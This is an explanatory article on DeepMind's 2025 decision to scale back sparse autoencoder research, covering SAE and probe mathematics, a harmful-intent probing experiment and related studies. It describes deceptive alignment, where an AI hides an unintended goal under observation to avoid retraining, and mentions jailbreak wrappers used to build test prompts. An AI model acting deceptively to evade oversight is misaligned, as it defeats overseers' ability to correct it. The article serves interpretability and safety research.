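# Why Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back sparse autoencoder research in 2025

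## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and DeepMind's announcement

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. In 2023 and 2024, researchers in the field put much of their effort into the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits a language model's internal activity into parts a person might be able to understand. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was scaling back its SAE research, seven months after releasing more than 400 SAEs to the public. In the team's own test, a much simpler method called a linear probe had been better at recognising harmful requests.

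DeepMind's decision may reflect doubt about sparse autoencoders alone, or a broader doubt that anyone can read a model's goals from its internals. To tell which, readers need to know what sparse autoencoders and linear probes compute, and what people had hoped to get from sparse autoencoders, the more elaborate method.

### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, at each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, the activations. The ones that matter here mostly belong to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

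h′ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms what is already there. Layers only add to the residual stream, so at layer 20 it is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. This makes it a natural place to look for what the model has computed about a text so far.

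Unfortunately the single numbers rarely mean much. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of all the numbers, and the directions overlap a little. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where φᵢ is the direction of the i-th concept and αᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. For any one token nearly all the weights should be zero, since most concepts have nothing to do with most words. This is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as one. They cite representations that no single direction captures, and work in which units with several unrelated meanings arose even though the network had room to keep the meanings apart.

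A sparse autoencoder takes the picture at face value and tries to recover both the directions and the weights. In the version that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out for DeepMind's own autoencoders, an encoder turns an activation x into a new list f(x), and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices W and the two vectors b. The function σ sets small values to zero. The new list is much longer than the old one. In Gemma Scope, it has between about 16,000 and about a million entries, while the activation has a few thousand. Each entry is a latent, and each latent has a direction, which is one column of W_dec. When a latent is active (above zero), the decoder multiplies its direction by the latent's value and adds the result to the reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues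 use the word "latent" to distinguish these learned units from the concepts that the model itself may use. Many earlier papers had called both "features". The later dispute is mostly about whether the latents match those concepts.

The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the active latents, and λ sets the penalty for each. Without that penalty, the autoencoder could use all its latents at once to copy the activation through, and training would not push any latent to represent something in particular. Researchers report the count as an average per token and call it L0. An L0 of 100 in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents means that fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a typical token. Lowering L0 makes the description shorter but less faithful.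 To measure this loss of faithfulness, Lieberum and colleagues replaced x with x̂ in the language model and recorded how much worse the model then predicted text.

The first autoencoders for language models penalized the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm) instead of the number of active latents. Gradient descent improves a network by following slopes, so it can't use a count, which is flat almost everywhere. The L1 penalty has a slope, but it also shrinks latents that should be strongly active. DeepMind's variant, the JumpReLU autoencoder, learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. It trains the thresholds with an estimate of the missing slope.

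Neither loss measures meaning, so researchers interpret each latent after training. They collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages share, or have another language model do this. The method produces clear descriptions for only some latents. Researchers have no set of correct descriptions to check theirs against, and in 2024 Lieberum and colleagues noted that the field had no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

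### Linear probes and how researchers score them

With a linear probe the researcher starts from a property, for instance whether a user is asking for help in doing harm, and collects prompts that have it and prompts that do not. The probe gives each activation a score,

s(x) = w·x + b

with one weight in w for every number in the activation. Training on the labelled examples picks the weights and the constant b so that positive examples score high and negative ones low. Since it draws on all the numbers, it also goes by the name of dense probe. It is a supervised method, meaning that it learns from labels. The autoencoder is unsupervised: it sees activations and nothing else.

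Before σ is applied, a latent is, like a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant. A probe learns its weights from labelled examples of one property, whereas a latent's weights come from training the autoencoder to rebuild every activation out of few parts. A probe can therefore find only a property that somebody thought to label, while an autoencoder may find one that nobody had in mind. Probing is an old technique that takes little compute, and it was widely used on language models well before 2020. Lieberum and colleagues contrast it with autoencoders, which "can be highly expensive and difficult to train".

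Researchers can also build a k-sparse SAE probe, a classifier that uses at most k of an autoencoder's latents, where k might be one or twenty. If the autoencoder has found the right concepts, a few latents should be enough. The baseline is the dense probe, a simpler method that the SAE probe must beat to show that it is useful. The downstream task is recognising harmful requests, which can be defined and scored without reference to interpretability.

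Most classifiers do well on new examples of the kind they were trained on. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test is harder because it uses a different kind of data, such as prompts from other sources or prompts that disguise requests in other ways. If every harmful prompt in the training set is long and every harmless one is short, a probe can get a perfect score by measuring length, but it will then miss short harmful prompts. Such accidental cues are called spurious correlations, and OOD tests are meant to expose them.

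The usual metric is the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful prompts are or on the threshold for flagging a prompt, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms in use.

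### What the field hoped for in 2023 and 2024

The idea behind sparse autoencoders dates from the 1990s, when neuroscientists broke natural images into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found that the patterns resembled those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2023 two groups, one of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied the same idea to the activations of language models and obtained latents that were much easier to interpret than single neurons. By mid-2024 researchers had scaled the method to models with billions of parameters and dictionaries of millions of latents, and could change a model's behaviour by turning some of those latents up or down.

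Sparse autoencoders found a lot of structure without labels, which raised hopes for the method. A member of DeepMind's team recalled these hopes as "finding unknown unknowns but also representing them crisply and ideally a complete decomposition", in an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied under the announcement. These are separate hopes, since an autoencoder could find unknown unknowns without being complete, and a complete one could still spread each concept over a dozen latents.

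Together, though, they suggested a plan for making AI systems safe. If the dictionary contains every concept the model uses, and each latent stands for one of them, then a person or another model can label the whole list, search it for dangerous entries such as deception, and monitor or disable those. Marks called this plan "enumerative safety" and came to think that many people, maybe most, had been excited about autoencoders as a step towards it, though he had not been. The plan is demanding because a dictionary that misses even a tenth of the concepts may miss the dangerous one.

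Some people most wanted to find a goal on such a list. A learned goal is an objective that a model acquires in training and that guides its behaviour, whether or not its developers intended it. Developers choose the training procedure but don't write the resulting goal into the network, so they have to infer it from what the model does. This inference can fail if a model with an unintended goal behaves well under observation because bad behaviour would get it retrained. As long as it can tell when it is being observed, it will give the same answers in every test as a model with the intended goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Barez and colleagues say that standard behavioural safeguards, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke a model into misbehaving), are not robust against it.

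Two models that would act differently when nobody is watching must differ somewhere inside. Researchers want to read goals from a model's internals because they would then not have to wait for the bad behaviour. Hoping to find a goal in a dictionary of latents also assumes that the activations represent it in a form as compact as one latent or one direction, which this argument does not establish.

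DeepMind's team put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders. In April 2024, its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic science on them (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). In August it released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders covering every layer and sublayer of two models in Google's open Gemma 2 family and selected layers of a third, larger one. Lieberum and colleagues counted more than 30 million learned features, though they warned that many probably overlap. They used more than a fifth as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk.

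In their paper, they wrote that the approach, if it succeeded, could help fix hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. But they called autoencoders an immature technique and said many open problems stood in the way of these uses.

One of those problems was that the listed features might not be basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), including Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, trained further autoencoders on the directions that a first one had learned. A latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a supposed basic unit splits like this, it is hard to say which of the two lists the model actually uses. They advised researchers either to look for basic units by other means or to pragmatically choose the autoencoder size that suits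 the task. The second option gives up much of the plan to list the model's features.

### The announcement of March 26, 2025

DeepMind's interpretability team announced the decision on March 26, 2025, in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers use. Eight people signed it: Lewis Smith and Senthooran Rajamanoharan as equal first contributors, then Arthur Conmy, Callum McDougall, János Kramár, Tom Lieberum, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda. All except McDougall had also signed the Gemma Scope paper, so most of the critics had helped build SAEs themselves. The post is the team's second progress update, a set of informal write-ups that they did not consider a good fit for a paper.

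Smith and colleagues wrote that, because of the probing result and parallel work, "we are deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". "Fundamental" here refers to research on understanding and improving the autoencoders themselves. In the same sentence, they kept existing autoencoders as "a tool in our toolkit". They could imagine returning to fundamental research for a particularly important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the method's core problems.

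DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs". It still expected them to help with exploratory debugging, where a researcher faces a puzzling behaviour and does not yet know what to look for. But it no longer expected them to be a game-changer, and it was also pessimistic about related methods such as transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. The team speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. It advised researchers who continue working on them to spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given L0 and more on finding out why SAEs fall short on practical tasks.

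Although the post announces a move away from SAE research, a good part of it is itself fundamental SAE research. It compares ways of training autoencoders for chat models and recommends taking one trained on general text and finetuning it on a little chat data. It also addresses a weakness in the L0 penalty, which controls only the average rate at which latents fire. An autoencoder can meet the same average with latents that all fire rarely, or with a few that fire all the time, often for no clear reason, and many that hardly fire at all. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith added a term that penalizes frequent firing more heavily, which largely removed the latents that fired too often but made reconstruction slightly worse. When a commenter objected that the new term might split up things that belong together, someone replying for the team agreed that this was plausible and said they would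 have checked it further had they continued the work.

The post lists three directions the team planned to pursue. The first is model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models, such as one model before and after a round of training, to find out what changed. The second is studying model organisms of deception. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease, so that they can test whether a method detects it. The third is interpreting "thinking models", which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. All three are interpretability research, and the second is about as close as the field gets to studying hidden goals. The signers still called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations "a crucial problem".

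The team was setting its own research priorities in a forum post, not making policy for Google DeepMind or Google. The shift was also narrower than the change of strategy the team published in December 2025. Google continued to release autoencoders. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 with autoencoders and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first author of Gemma Scope 2, McDougall, had signed the March post.

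## The experiment on detecting harmful intent

The probing result behind the March announcement came from a broader project. Smith and colleagues had no list of true concepts to check their sparse autoencoders' latents against, so they looked for an indirect test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, people should already be able to use them for something that simpler methods couldn't do. They wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and gave autoencoders a fair chance of beating other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts, with an out-of-distribution test set.

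### Why a few latents might generalise better

The team expected the dense probe to perform better on familiar data, since it is supervised and the autoencoder is not. They thought a sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar data.

The team reasoned that a classifier picks up noise, true signal and spurious correlations from its training examples. Enough data removes the noise, which comes from quirks of the particular examples, but leaves the other two. A dense probe can put a little weight on each of several thousand numbers, so it can use dozens of faint accidental cues alongside the real signal. A k-sparse probe with k = 5 can use only five latents. If the autoencoder has one latent for violence and another for the wording people use to get round a model's safeguards, the probe should pick those and have no capacity left for trivia such as punctuation.

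This only works if harmful intent is, as the team had assumed, a fairly simple logical combination of a few basic concepts. Some of these, such as danger and violence, would make a request harmful, while others would only tend to accompany harmful requests. The team also assumed that the autoencoder would have a single latent, or a small cluster of them, for each concept.

Ideally, the sparse probe would have beaten the dense probe, but the team would also have been encouraged if it had come close in a recognisably different way. Even if it failed, the experiment would provide a benchmark for later autoencoders.

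### The prompts, the model and the probes

The team labelled a prompt harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The distinction matters because of jailbreaks, rewordings that get a model to comply with a request it would normally turn down. A probe that merely read off the model's coming refusal would miss every successful jailbreak. (The label describes what the user wants, which is a different matter from any goal of the model's own.)

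The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set combined AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, with an internal chat dataset and an over-refusal benchmark of prompts that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake.

A probe could do well on these datasets alone just by telling their styles apart, so the team disguised both harmful and harmless prompts. They wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks, which were mostly role-play framings, plus a string of characters found by an optimisation procedure. They also took alarming text and asked for a harmless task, such as counting its words, so that the vocabulary stayed the same but the intent was innocent. The training set used four jailbreaks and two of the harmless rewordings,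 and the OOD set used two more of each. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make generalisation harder.

The experiment used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a nine-billion-parameter model. Probes were most reliable at layer 20 of 42, where each activation has 3,584 numbers. A linear classifier with that many weights can usually separate 4,046 points even if they are labelled at random, so a perfect training score for the dense probe means very little, and the probe has to be judged on the other two sets. The training score is more informative for a probe on one latent, because fitting that probe only involves choosing the latent and a threshold.

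A prompt yields one activation per token, but the classifier has to give a single answer for the whole prompt. The team tried two ways of doing this. In max-probing, they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt and classified the prompt from those maxima. The other method used only the values at the token that marks the end of the user's turn. Max-probing was generally best, but the single token did about as well. The team guessed that the model already collects information about the prompt's harmfulness at that token. If so, this task gave little advantage to a method that is good at picking up clues scattered through a long text.

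The autoencoders may also have been poorly suited to the chat model. In Gemma Scope, the team had trained them on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. After some disappointing early scores, the team suspected that these autoencoders lacked latents specific to conversation. Training new ones from scratch on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones on it helped by about the same amount, and the team used the fine-tuned versions from then on. They also tried resetting a share of the latents before fine-tuning, in case none were free to learn something new, and adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data. Neither had an effect they could distinguish from noise. These results make it unlikely that the autoencoders underperformed simply because they had been trained on the wrong kind of text.

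To build the k-sparse probes, the team tried k from 2 to 50 and chose latents in two ways. The first method ranked latents by how much their average value differed between harmful and harmless training prompts. The second fit a classifier with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, then refit it without the penalty on the latents whose weights weren't zero. The two methods gave similar results, so the outcome doesn't seem to depend on how the latents were chosen, at least among methods that use the training labels.

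Finally, the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. This was a diagnostic that nobody would use in practice, since it takes more compute than probing x directly. The reconstruction is built from all the active latents, so a probe on x̂ is not limited to k latents, and any performance it loses relative to a probe on x must be due to the autoencoder.

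### The scores

Only some of the results have exact numbers. The table gives the dense probe's AUROC and how much worse a linear probe performs when trained on SAE reconstructions.

| | Training | Held-out, same kind | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss on reconstructions, original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss on reconstructions, fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

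The dense probe's result surprised the team almost as much as the autoencoders' failure did. The probe computes only a weighted sum, but it correctly identified harmful intent, a seemingly complicated property, on datasets and jailbreaks it was not trained on. Smith and colleagues concluded that developers could already use such probes as low-compute monitors.

The team shows the scores for the latent-based probes only in plots, and its descriptions of those plots differ somewhat. According to the summary, a k-sparse probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set and then does distinctly worse than the dense probe on OOD data. In the detailed results, the team writes that k of at least 5 "largely closes the gap", though a small one generally remains. The summary also describes single latents as much worse and unable even to fit the training set, whereas in the detailed results the best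 latent of a fine-tuned autoencoder comes close to the dense probe in some cases. These descriptions need not contradict each other, since a difference of a few hundredths near the top of the scale can be called either small or distinct. In both, sparse probes that did nearly perfectly on familiar data transferred worse than dense ones, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

According to the team's summary, fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. That figure can't refer to the reconstructions, where fine-tuning closed only 0.009 of the 0.048 gap, about a fifth.

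The loss on reconstructions is the most informative number of the experiment. Write the activation as x = x̂ + ε, where ε is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Any linear probe then splits the same way,

w·x = w·x̂ + w·ε

and a probe on x̂ has to do without the last term. On familiar prompts this hardly matters. On OOD prompts, if the losses are in AUROC like the other scores, the probe drops from about 0.999 to about 0.951. In terms of pairs, the dense probe ranks about one harmful-harmless pair in a thousand the wrong way round, and the probe on reconstructions about one in twenty. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the autoencoders discard information relevant to harmful intent.

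The natural reading is that the OOD reconstructions lack information the probe needs, but another is possible. The team trained the probe on reconstructions of familiar prompts, so it may have learned a slightly different direction from the dense probe's, one that worked equally well in training but less well on other prompts. The OOD reconstructions could then still contain the information, but not along the direction the probe uses. Training a probe on reconstructions of some OOD prompts, and testing it on others of the same kind, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

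### A toy calculation

A sparse probe can lose even if nothing is wrong with the autoencoder. The following illustration uses invented numbers and does not describe Gemma.

Suppose a concept takes up ten latents equally, and their directions are at right angles to one another. On each latent, harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones by the same average amount δ. Around those averages the scores scatter with normal noise of standard deviation 1, independently from latent to latent. A standard measure of how well two classes separate is d′, the distance between their averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A single latent gives d′ = δ. Adding up k latents multiplies the distance by k but the noise only by √k, so d′ = δ√k. Let the dense probe, which can use all ten, reach d′ = 4. Then δ is 4/√10, or about 1.26, and the best k latents give

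d′ = 4√(k/10)

To turn this into an AUROC, draw one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. The difference between their scores is d′ on average and has a standard deviation of √2, so the harmful prompt comes out on top with probability

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Latents used | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
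| 5 | 2.83 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.998 |

In this example, every latent cleanly represents part of the concept, the dictionary isn't missing any part of it, and there are no spurious correlations. A probe using one latent still does much worse than the dense probe, and a probe using five does slightly worse, which roughly matches how the team described its own plots. The sparse probes do worse because the concept is broad and their few latents cover only part of it.

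So far, the example makes the sparse probe worse on all data, whereas the team found the gap mainly on OOD data. The ceiling of the AUROC scale can explain this too. Suppose that on familiar prompts the dense probe has d′ = 8. The five-latent probe then has d′ of about 5.7, and both score 1.0 to four decimal places. Now suppose that moving to unfamiliar prompts halves the separation on every latent. The dense probe's AUROC falls to 0.998 and the five-latent probe's to 0.977. The sparse probe appears to generalise worse, even though it has learned no accidental pattern and the shift has weakened both probes by the same factor. It already had less signal on familiar prompts, but both scores were too close to 1.0 for the difference to show.

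A gap on out-of-distribution data is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the sparse probe relied on the wrong features. The real gap may have arisen differently, since actual latents overlap, share noise and are mostly inactive.

### Four candidate explanations

Smith and colleagues list four things that could have gone wrong and guess that more than one did. These explanations have very different implications for sparse autoencoders.

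Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts. If so, even a perfect autoencoder, with latents that match the model's own concepts one for one, would perform worse than a dense probe, as in the toy example. The team sees two possible interpretations. The first is that the method has a fundamental problem, because people want to monitor things like harmful intent, and a well-functioning autoencoder that doesn't isolate them is the wrong tool. The second is that the concept itself is fuzzy and depends on the values of whoever wrote the labelling rules. Against the second, the team points out that the dense probe worked very well on other people's datasets, which should not happen if the labels were a matter of taste. This is a fair point but not decisive, since the people who built HarmBench and AdvBench may have had much the same requests in mind.

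A second possibility is that a few basic concepts would be enough, but the autoencoder hasn't learned them cleanly. One known defect is feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on certain cases because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for weapons might not fire on a prompt about one particular weapon. A sparse probe that relies on the general latent could then do well on the training prompts but miss new prompts on which that latent doesn't fire.

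Another possibility is that the dictionary lacks some of the directions that make up harmful intent, so the sparse probe has to approximate them with other latents. The drop in probe performance on SAE reconstructions fits this explanation best. Later work also supports it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known ground-truth features and found that they recovered only 9% of them. The recovery rate may be higher or lower on real activations, but a similar rate would mean that a dictionary of Gemma's concepts could have many gaps. Unclean latents and missing directions would both be failures of current training methods. If they are the cause, better autoencoders might still outperform the dense probe, and the result is only weak evidence against the idea behind SAEs.

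The last explanation concerns the hypothesis itself. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, so it can learn crisp latents for accidental patterns as well as for those a safety researcher would call meaningful. A sparse probe picks whichever latents best predict the training labels, even if they are accidental. The team saw this in an early version of the experiment, where a latent for question marks was among the best at separating the two training datasets. Under this explanation, autoencoders could still make good probes if a person first removed the latents that looked irrelevant.

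Sam Marks objected to the test for reasons close to the first and last of these. He would not have expected sparse probes to generalise much better than dense ones even if the autoencoder had decomposed the activations perfectly. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classifiers. He would consider the test fair if a person read the latents and decided which ones the probe could use. Without that step, the experiment makes no use of the latents' interpretability, because the selection methods would have worked the same way if every latent had been uninterpretable.

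Neel Nanda replied that a narrow loss wouldn't have bothered him, but that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of them or because the autoencoders were poor. He added that his team disagreed over how much weight to give the probing result. The toy calculation somewhat weakens his inference, because it produces the gap even though all the right concepts are present. The calculation doesn't affect his more practical point that people need to detect harmful intent, and that doing so less well than a linear probe counts against a tool whatever the reason.

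A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued that a sparse autoencoder could score lower than a probe even if it correctly found the model's own concept of harmful intent. That concept might differ slightly from the one used to label the benchmarks, with a correlation of, say, 0.98. A probe trained on the labels would learn the benchmarks' concept and score higher, but the model's concept would be more useful for understanding the model. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of human labels.

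Another group, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), ran a similar test and got the opposite result. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, they first searched for latents that cause refusal by changing latents and checking whether the model still refused. This left 7 latents in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one probe on those latents and another on the dense activations, using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. They then tested both probes on a mix of such requests and disguised harmful ones that had succeeded in getting the model to comply. The sparse probe was right 86% of the time on Gemma, compared with 68% for the dense probe, and 75% on Llama, compared with 51%.

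The sparse probe's higher score doesn't overturn DeepMind's result, because the two experiments used different labels. Yeo and colleagues wanted the probe to track refusal, so when the model complied with a disguised harmful request, they counted "harmless" as the right answer. The dense probe for Llama classified 97% of those requests as harmful, so it was right only 3% of the time. By DeepMind's definition it would have been right 97% of the time, and the sparse probe's accuracy would have fallen from 66% to about a third. The dense probe was detecting the user's intent, while the sparse probe's latents were detecting whether the model would refuse. This supports the commenter's suspicion that using a human label as the target favoured the dense probe.

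### Limits of the design

The experiment's clearest limit is that the dense probe scored about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data, so an autoencoder could have improved on it by at most 0.001. In practice, the experiment could not have shown an advantage for autoencoders even if they had one. It could still show that they did worse, and it did. That result is some evidence against autoencoders, but their failure to beat the dense probe is very weak evidence that they have no advantage.

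Later work by a team that included four people who had signed the March 2025 post suggests that the ceiling was specific to this dataset. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Malicious requests in this area closely resemble ordinary questions from people who defend computer systems, and the test sets included very long prompts, multi-turn conversations and automated attacks on the monitor. The team found that "probes fail to generalize under important production distribution shifts". Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team designed new kinds of probe for the purpose, and jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained a partly unsolved problem. On data like this, a better method could measurably improve on the results. The team compared their probes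 with one another and with language models prompted to act as classifiers, so whether autoencoders would have done any better remains open.

Data cleaning also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The team used its autoencoders to spot formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, then removed those differences before training any of the probes it reports on. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", since the dense probe would presumably have learned the accidental cues and then done worse on OOD data. The problem is somewhat more serious than a slight bias, because the sparse probe was supposed to do better by ignoring accidental patterns, and the cleaning removed the most obvious ones before the test. The team replies that, given time, it could plausibly have found them by other means. That may be so, and it would justify the cleaning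 in practice, but the raw data would have provided a better test of the original hypothesis, with a person removing suspicious latents from the sparse probe and no such help for the dense one.

The evidence is also narrow, covering one property, one model and one OOD set. The team wondered whether its setup was too noisy to show differences between versions of fine-tuning, and whether a larger dataset would have helped. Results can vary a good deal from one unfamiliar dataset to another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares single latents with linear probes at telling whether a question is answerable. A few latents matched the linear probe on one unfamiliar dataset, but both methods did badly on another. A stricter design holds out many datasets in turn, as *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) does with 13 benchmarks of malicious prompts. It scores each benchmark against the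 same pool of harmless prompts, so a change in score can't come from a change in the harmless prompts.

It is also unclear what the dense probe had learned. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the activations of seven open models and got results that seem to contradict DeepMind's. The training data combined Alpaca with one of two sets of harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts of the same kind, but they recognised only 0% to 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Classifiers that only counted words did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. When the researchers replaced the harmful part of a request with something innocent and kept its grammar, the probes still classified most of the requests as malicious.

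Part of the conflict comes from the choice of metric. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold. If every score is lower on a new dataset, all the harmful prompts can fall below the threshold, giving zero accuracy on them, even though they still score higher than the harmless ones and the AUROC is still 1.0. Their figures are compatible with some shift of this kind, since the same probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset. The training data also differed. DeepMind's included harmful requests in disguise and alarming text with innocent intent, which train a classifier not to rely on vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues used plain requests. Their result on the innocent rewrites is harder to explain by the choice of metric, and it shows that a probe can look perfect on familiar data while relying mostly on phrasing.

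DeepMind's comparison did not include a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. Tsatsos (2026) included one in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for four open base models on 450 prompts from XSTest, a test suite in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. On XSTest the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they were using information beyond vocabulary. On a second set, drawn mostly from an over-refusal benchmark called OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. DeepMind's probe had about nine times as many training examples, including disguised ones, and may well have done better than his. But without a text-only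 baseline, we can't tell how much of its 0.999 score came from wording and how much from intent. That uncertainty affects the claim that linear probes are good at detecting harmful intent more than it affects the ranking, because the sparse probes had the same prompts and presumably the same surface cues.

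## DeepMind's case: repeated losses to simpler methods

Smith and colleagues called the harmful-intent result disheartening but not enough on its own to make DeepMind's team change course. They also pointed to other researchers who had tried sparse autoencoders for probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model, mostly without beating simpler methods. Their case rests on all these results together, so it depends on how good the separate studies were and how much they had in common.

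### Why several weak results might add up

The team assumed, as in its own experiment, that a tool that will matter later should already do something new today. Sam Marks made a similar argument in the discussion under the post, writing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version of it should be useful already.

The premise might not hold for a tool that becomes useful only above some threshold of quality, such as, arguably, a dictionary meant to list every dangerous concept. But many people had also hoped that autoencoders would make everyday interpretability work easier, and that benefit should have appeared early.

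Smith and colleagues thought that any single result was weak evidence, because a failure might come from a task that doesn't suit autoencoders and a success might be cherry-picked. They worried more about how rare successes were. If autoencoders were a big step forward, they wrote, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines".

Some invented numbers illustrate this reasoning. Suppose a greatly superior tool would lose half of the comparisons that researchers happen to try, while an ordinary tool would lose 90%. Starting from even odds, one loss raises the probability that the tool is ordinary to 64%, because it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Four losses multiply the odds by 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, which raises the probability to 91%. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent. Four losses with the same hidden cause would provide little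 more evidence than one.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of the parallel studies. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each prompt. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

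They designed the comparison to imitate a practitioner who uses whichever method looks best. For each task they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the pool and repeated the procedure. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUROC in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because validation data are a limited sample, so a method that does well on them by chance may displace a better one.

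The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more when good data were scarce, because a ready-made set of concepts should then be more useful. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, and in other runs varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes were now chosen on validation data in up to 40 tasks, but average performance still did not improve. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because corrupted validation data can't be used to choose fairly between methods, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe. The SAE probe again had no average advantage.

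To test distribution shift, the researchers trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered versions, such as translated prompts or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression generalised better overall than probes on the autoencoder's latents. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The autoencoder's latent for mentions of living rooms scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

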